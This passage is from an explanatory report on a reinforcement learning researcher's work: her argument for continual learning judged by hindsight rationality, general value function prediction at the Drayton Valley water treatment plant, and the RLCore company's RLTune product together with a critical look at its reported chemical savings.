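*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) went further and questioned the usual definition of the problem. White wrote it with Elelimy, David Szepesvari and Bowling, her former doctoral supervisor. In the traditional view, an agent stops learning once it finds the best policy, but a continual learner has no such end point.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) made the case in detail in an earlier version, in which they thank White for her insights. They identified four habits that support each other. Researchers model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. They look for an optimal policy, judge it by its expected total reward, and test it in environments that restart after each episode. Real environments don't restart, so an agent can't return to the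 same situation many times to measure its average reward there.

They proposed modelling the world as a history process, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. They would judge the agent by its behaviour throughout its life, using a standard called hindsight rationality. At each moment, this standard compares the reward the agent can expect from then on with the reward it could expect if it changed its policy in a systematic way, such as always using one fixed policy. Suppose the agent can expect 4, 6 and 5 in three successive situations, and the fixed policy would give 7, 6 and 5. The agent's average shortfall, or regret, is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. An agent is hindsight rational if its average regret shrinks to zero for every policy change in a chosen set.

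One objection is that nobody can observe what the agent would have earned under a policy it didn't follow. Bowling and Elelimy replied that this can be estimated with the probability ratios used in off-policy learning, as long as the agent acts randomly enough. A second objection is that a different policy would have led the agent into different situations. They deliberately ignore this effect and consider only how well the alternative policy would do from the situations the agent actually reached. Emphatic learning similarly starts from the states visited by the behaviour policy.

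They accepted a third objection. Two agents usually encounter different situations, so the one with less regret isn't necessarily the better agent. An agent could have low regret because it ended up where no policy earns much reward. Hindsight rationality can therefore show whether an agent is adapting well to its circumstances, but it can't produce a simple ranking, and Bowling and Elelimy conceded that benchmarks may still need expected reward. They also left the design of suitable test environments to later work. For now, k-percent tuning is the more usable of the two proposals, even though its experiments rely on the Markov decision processes that White and her co-authors want to replace.

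Some of her collaborators have since applied the argument to commercial systems. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which White did not co-author, adopts the definition of a policy from the paper on foundations. Its main examples include Lyft, which matched drivers with riders using reinforcement learning that continued after deployment and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue. Behdin and colleagues also recognize that some systems don't need to keep learning, such as a checkers program that has already solved the game and can't improve its results by playing more.

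## How did her research reach water treatment plants, and what does she say about AI in use?

White's research reached water treatment through a small test plant in Drayton Valley, a town in central Alberta. She and her colleagues first learned to predict the plant's sensor readings. RLCore, the company she co-founded, now sells software that adjusts a plant's settings automatically. The company and its customers report chemical savings of 13% to 47%, but these are their own figures.

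### Why a treatment plant suits reinforcement learning

Drayton Valley takes its water from the North Saskatchewan River. Its treatment plant adds chemicals that make fine particles clump together, then pulls the water through membrane filters. The filters clog, so every few hours the plant pumps clean water backwards through them, a process called backwashing.

Because the river changes with the seasons, a chemical dose that suits January may be wrong in May. The water is clean under the winter ice, but the spring thaw brings mud and organic matter, and heavy rain in early summer brings more.

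The plant's sensors send data continuously, but operators typically change the dose no more than once a day. "People can't sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes," White said in WaterWorld's 2026 article *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*.

Decisions also have delayed effects. A new dose changes the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but too much of the chemical can make the filter less efficient over months. Value functions are meant for this kind of problem, where the cheapest dose today could be expensive in the long run.

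According to *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025), RLCore started with water partly because most plants can't afford the automated control systems sold to the energy industry.

However, trial and error is risky with a town's drinking water. White led a project that put a miniature treatment plant inside the real one, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020). Her partners were Amii, the town and ISL Adapt, an offshoot of the engineering firm that was upgrading the town's plant. They added many sensors that normal plants don't have. Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) says all the water from the miniature plant went into the sewer, so the experiments couldn't affect the town's drinking water. Adam White told Davidson (2021), in *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water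 in rural community*, that the researchers could foul the filters on purpose to find out which sensors they needed.

### Predicting the plant

*GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which White co-wrote with Janjua, Shah, Adam White, Marlos Machado and others, is the main published research behind this work. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could predict a treatment plant's sensor readings well enough to make automatic control worth trying. They don't name the plant, but it is almost certainly Drayton Valley's.

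The plant had 480 sensors, each reporting once a second, for 31 million observations a year. The researchers dropped the sensors that never changed and kept 185. The remaining data was still messy because readings jump when an operator cleans a dirty sensor, and many sensors behave differently during backwashing. A fire in the town or runoff from farms upstream can also affect the plant, and no sensor can detect these events in advance.

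To help with this, the researchers gave the agent a simple memory. It received each current reading along with a running average that gave more weight to recent ones. It also received 14 numbers describing what the plant was doing, such as filtering or backwashing.

The agent learned general value functions, which extend value functions from reward to any signal, such as the pressure on a filter. Each one predicts the sum of all later readings, with more distant readings counting for less.

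Suppose each reading counts for 90% as much as the one before it. If the pressure stays at 1 forever, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. Now suppose the pressure later jumps to 2 and stays there. The total is 11.2 with 20 more readings of 1 before the jump, 13.5 with 10, and 18.1 with 2. A correct prediction therefore starts to rise well before the pressure does. The study used 99% instead of 90%, so its predictions covered roughly the next 100 seconds.

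The more familiar alternative is to predict the reading exactly 100 seconds from now, but the agent then has to wait 100 seconds before it can learn from that prediction. With temporal-difference learning, it can correct a general value function after one second, using the new reading plus 99% of its new prediction.

In the first experiment, the agent trained on four days of data from November 2022, then made predictions throughout the fifth day. Janjua and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on five sensors, dividing each error by the natural variation in what the agent was predicting. General value functions had the lower error on all five. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable because the targets differ, and a smoothed sum is probably easier to predict than a single spiky reading. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent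 can learn these predictions on real plant data than that they are better forecasts.

The more important comparison for White's research was between an agent that kept learning and one that stopped. On the five-day data, stopping did no obvious harm, since the fifth day was much like the first four. The researchers then set a harder test:

1. Both agents trained on data from November 1 to 23.
2. The researchers used November 24 to 30 to choose how fast the learning agent should update.
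3. Both agents made predictions from December 1 to 7. This time they received a reading every ten seconds, so they had to look about 17 minutes ahead.

Both agents started far from the correct values. The agent that kept learning soon reached them and then stayed close, while the frozen agent could not adjust.

This supports the case for continual learning that White and her colleagues later made in their 2025 papers, using data from a working plant instead of a game. But the evidence is limited to plots for two sensors (incoming water temperature and filter pressure) over one week. The researchers also compared continual learning only with no further learning. An agent retrained every night might have done nearly as well, and an earlier project on cooling commercial buildings updated its controller once a day.

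The study's agent was predicting what would happen under the plant's normal operation, so its learning was on-policy, and the study doesn't show that White's off-policy algorithms are useful in a plant. Janjua and colleagues mention the gradient methods that White helped develop but found that ordinary temporal-difference learning worked well enough.

They also tested prediction on its own by replaying recorded data in order. This is as good as a live test because predictions don't change the water. Control is harder to test this way because the records don't include what would have happened with doses nobody tried.

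### From test plant to company

White was already commercialising the work by then. In October 2023 the University of Alberta announced that its new Innovation Fund had chosen RL Core Technologies as its first company from a shortlist of about 50. The fund invests in start-ups with money from private donors and public partners. "We're going for something ambitious that can have a very high impact," said White, the company's chief executive and co-founder. The same month, Vollick reported that the pilot filtration system would move to live testing with industry partners.

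White founded RL Core Technologies with Adam White and Alden Christianson. In December 2024 it raised US$5 million in seed funding, led by TQ Ventures with Flying Fish Ventures, according to FinSMEs' *RL Core Technologies Closes $5M Seed Funding* (2024). By June 2025 its software was adjusting the chemicals and filter washing at Drayton Valley's full-size plant. The software is in three water and wastewater plants across Alberta and British Columbia, according to Amii's *From Research to Reality*.

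RLCore launched its product, RLTune, at a water industry conference in Washington in June 2026. The launch announcement, issued through Business Wire, gives the company's founding date as October 2024, but the business must have begun earlier, because it had won the university's investment a year before that date. The date might refer to a new legal entity set up before the seed round, but the announcement includes no explanation.

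White's own job has also changed. In November 2025 she was still chief executive, and in Alberta Enterprise Corporation's *Optimizing Efficiency In Water and Wastewater Management* (2025) she described recruiting a president. (Alberta Enterprise invests in Flying Fish, so it has a stake in RL Core's success.) The president was presumably Ganesh Rao, who has that title in *Who We Are*, RL Core's earlier list of its leaders. By June 2026 Rao was chief executive and White was chief technology officer, the post Adam White had held. The announcement also calls Rao a co-founder, although the 2024 reports name only the other three.

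The move put White in charge of the technology, which is closer to her research. Andy Patterson, her co-author on gradient methods, is on the same list as head of machine learning.

### How RLTune works

RLTune runs on a computer inside the plant, on top of the existing control system. According to RL Core's *The RL Tune Architecture*, the plant needs something to adjust, such as a pump or valve, and a sensor that measures the result. It also needs a connection through which the software can read data and write new settings.

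Operators first tell the agent what to aim for and which limits to respect. In Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RLCore, said that the company and the operators agree on hard limits, such as for chemical concentrations and pump speeds, before an agent goes live. If they allow a dose between 20 and 40 milligrams per litre, for example, the agent may choose 27 but never 45.

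The agent then does its initial training on historical data, usually from a year or two of operation. This addresses a problem White has worked on for years: an agent that starts from nothing needs a great deal of experience, much of it mistakes. The data also contains the operators' past decisions. White told WaterWorld that the agent learns from those decisions indirectly and can then improve on them because it has finer control.

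Much of White's academic work is on off-policy learning, which includes learning from operators' decisions to find a better policy. But the company describes its method only as "constrained reinforcement learning", so it is unclear whether RLTune uses any algorithms she helped design.

After the warm-up, the agent makes small changes to the settings and keeps learning from the results. RLCore's evaluation plan allows up to two weeks to measure the plant under its usual control, then tracks the plant's performance under the agent until week 26. This period is long enough to catch some slow effects on the filters, but it covers only half of the river's yearly cycle.

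Operators can take over at any time. Rao gave WaterWorld the example of an operator who knows that a football game will increase the load on a plant, information the agent doesn't have. White said the agent doesn't learn directly from what operators do when they take over.

### What the company says it has saved

RLCore has published results for two sites, Drayton Valley and the Gold Bar wastewater plant in Edmonton. At Gold Bar, which the utility EPCOR runs, the agent controls scrubbers that use chemicals to remove foul-smelling hydrogen sulphide from the air. The company's figures come from its *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* and *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent*, and from a list of results on its website. *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, from Alberta Municipalities, the association that represents the province's towns and cities, adds one more figure.

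| Plant and process | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Drayton Valley, chemical dosing | Chemical costs down 13%; average response time cut from 12 hours to 1 | RL Core |
| Drayton Valley, backwashing | Water flows through the filters 25% more easily after 10 months | RL Core |
| Drayton Valley, backwashing | 15% less water wasted | Alberta Municipalities |
| Gold Bar, scrubbers | Chemical costs down 25% | Alberta Enterprise Corporation |
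| EPCOR, scrubbers | Chemicals down 47% | RL Core |

The two scrubber figures are hard to reconcile. One may refer to cost and the other to quantity, or they may cover different periods. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* supports the lower figure. It describes a saving of about 25% at a major wastewater plant, which implies the plant had been spending about $300,000 a year on these chemicals.

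The website's list also credits EPCOR with a 14.6% reduction in backwashing. The attribution looks like a mistake, since the figure nearly matches the one Alberta Municipalities gives for Drayton Valley, and the entry mentions the kind of filter used there.

RLCore compared its filters with a second set in the same plant, but an agent from ISL ran that second set until September 2025. For much of the period, the comparison was therefore between two agents, and it provides little evidence of how RLCore's agent would compare with human operators. RLCore suggests that its agent may make the filters last longer. They cost $3 million to replace about every ten years, so one extra year would be worth $300,000, but nobody will know for some time whether the town gets it.

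At the launch, RLCore claimed that live deployments had improved chemical and energy use by 15–25%. The 13% saving at Drayton Valley is below that range, and none of the results in the table is for energy. When Rao spoke to WaterWorld, a new customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month had only simulated results. The simulation predicted savings of 15% or 20%, and Rao said that even 5% would make the company happy.

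The customers are satisfied. Shelley Terry, who manages infrastructure for Drayton Valley, said in the announcement that chemical use was down and that the plant had fewer surprises. In a testimonial for RL Core, EPCOR's Nathaniel Papay credited the agent with savings on scrubber chemicals. Their support is some evidence that the agent works, because they run the plants and pay the bills, but it doesn't replace measurements. Alberta Municipalities, the most independent source, reports savings of 13% and 15% but doesn't say who measured them.

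Outsiders could check the agent's effect at Gold Bar, because EPCOR has to tell the province every year how much of each chemical its scrubbers consume, as EPCOR's *2025 Annual Wastewater System Report* (2026) shows. Comparing the years before and after the agent arrived would help, but it wouldn't establish whether the agent caused any change. Hydrogen sulphide levels depend on the weather, and in 2025 they exceeded Alberta's air quality objectives mostly in August and September, when it was warm and there was little rain to flush the sewers. EPCOR was also making other improvements to odour control. A convincing test would switch the agent on and off under similar conditions, or run it on some scrubbers and not others.

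Until someone does that, the reported savings are plausible but unproven. The best-supported claim is that two public utilities have let a learning agent control part of a working plant, and both have publicly endorsed it.

### What White says about AI

White mostly talks about AI as help for people with too much to do. She told WaterWorld that she thinks of RLTune as "a very focused operator intern" and added, "So we're not really replacing what they do." The comparison fits the software's narrow job but understates its independence, since RLTune changes the chemical dose every five minutes without asking, which few plants would let an intern do.

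She had presented a more general version of this idea in a May 2022 keynote. According to Amii's summary, *The Future of AI and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), she argued for "supportive AI", in which people make the important higher-level decisions and the AI handles lower-level ones. In one example, a robot would assess a patient's information and recommend options, and the doctor would choose the treatment with the patient's preferences in mind. RLTune divides the work in the same way, with operators setting the goals and limits.

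"Reinforcement learning in the real world is coming," White told Amii before that talk, comparing it to machine learning, which had been rare a few years earlier but was by then everywhere. The two obstacles she named were that agents need too much experience to learn a task and have trouble staying stable while they take in new information over long periods.

White has also stressed the problem of representation learning, or finding useful features in raw observations. She discussed it in a video interview with RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, while she was an assistant professor at Alberta (between 2017 and 2020). She argued for learning representations incrementally, as the data arrives. The water study shows why this matters, since the researchers had to design the agent's memory by hand.

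As an entrepreneur, she has had to explain that the AI she works on isn't a chatbot. "Now, when people think AI, they always think LLMs or ChatGPT," she told Hemmadi in June 2025. That November she said RLCore's larger ambition was "to democratize AI for industrial operations" by making software that a plant's own experts can set up.

White has given interviews to Amii, CIFAR, The Logic, WaterWorld, RBC Borealis and the radio programme behind Terra Informa's *Machine Learning and the Environment*. The published quotations and summaries of these interviews cover reinforcement learning, water treatment, start-ups and the environment. They include no remarks by her on artificial general intelligence, catastrophic risk or the regulation of AI.
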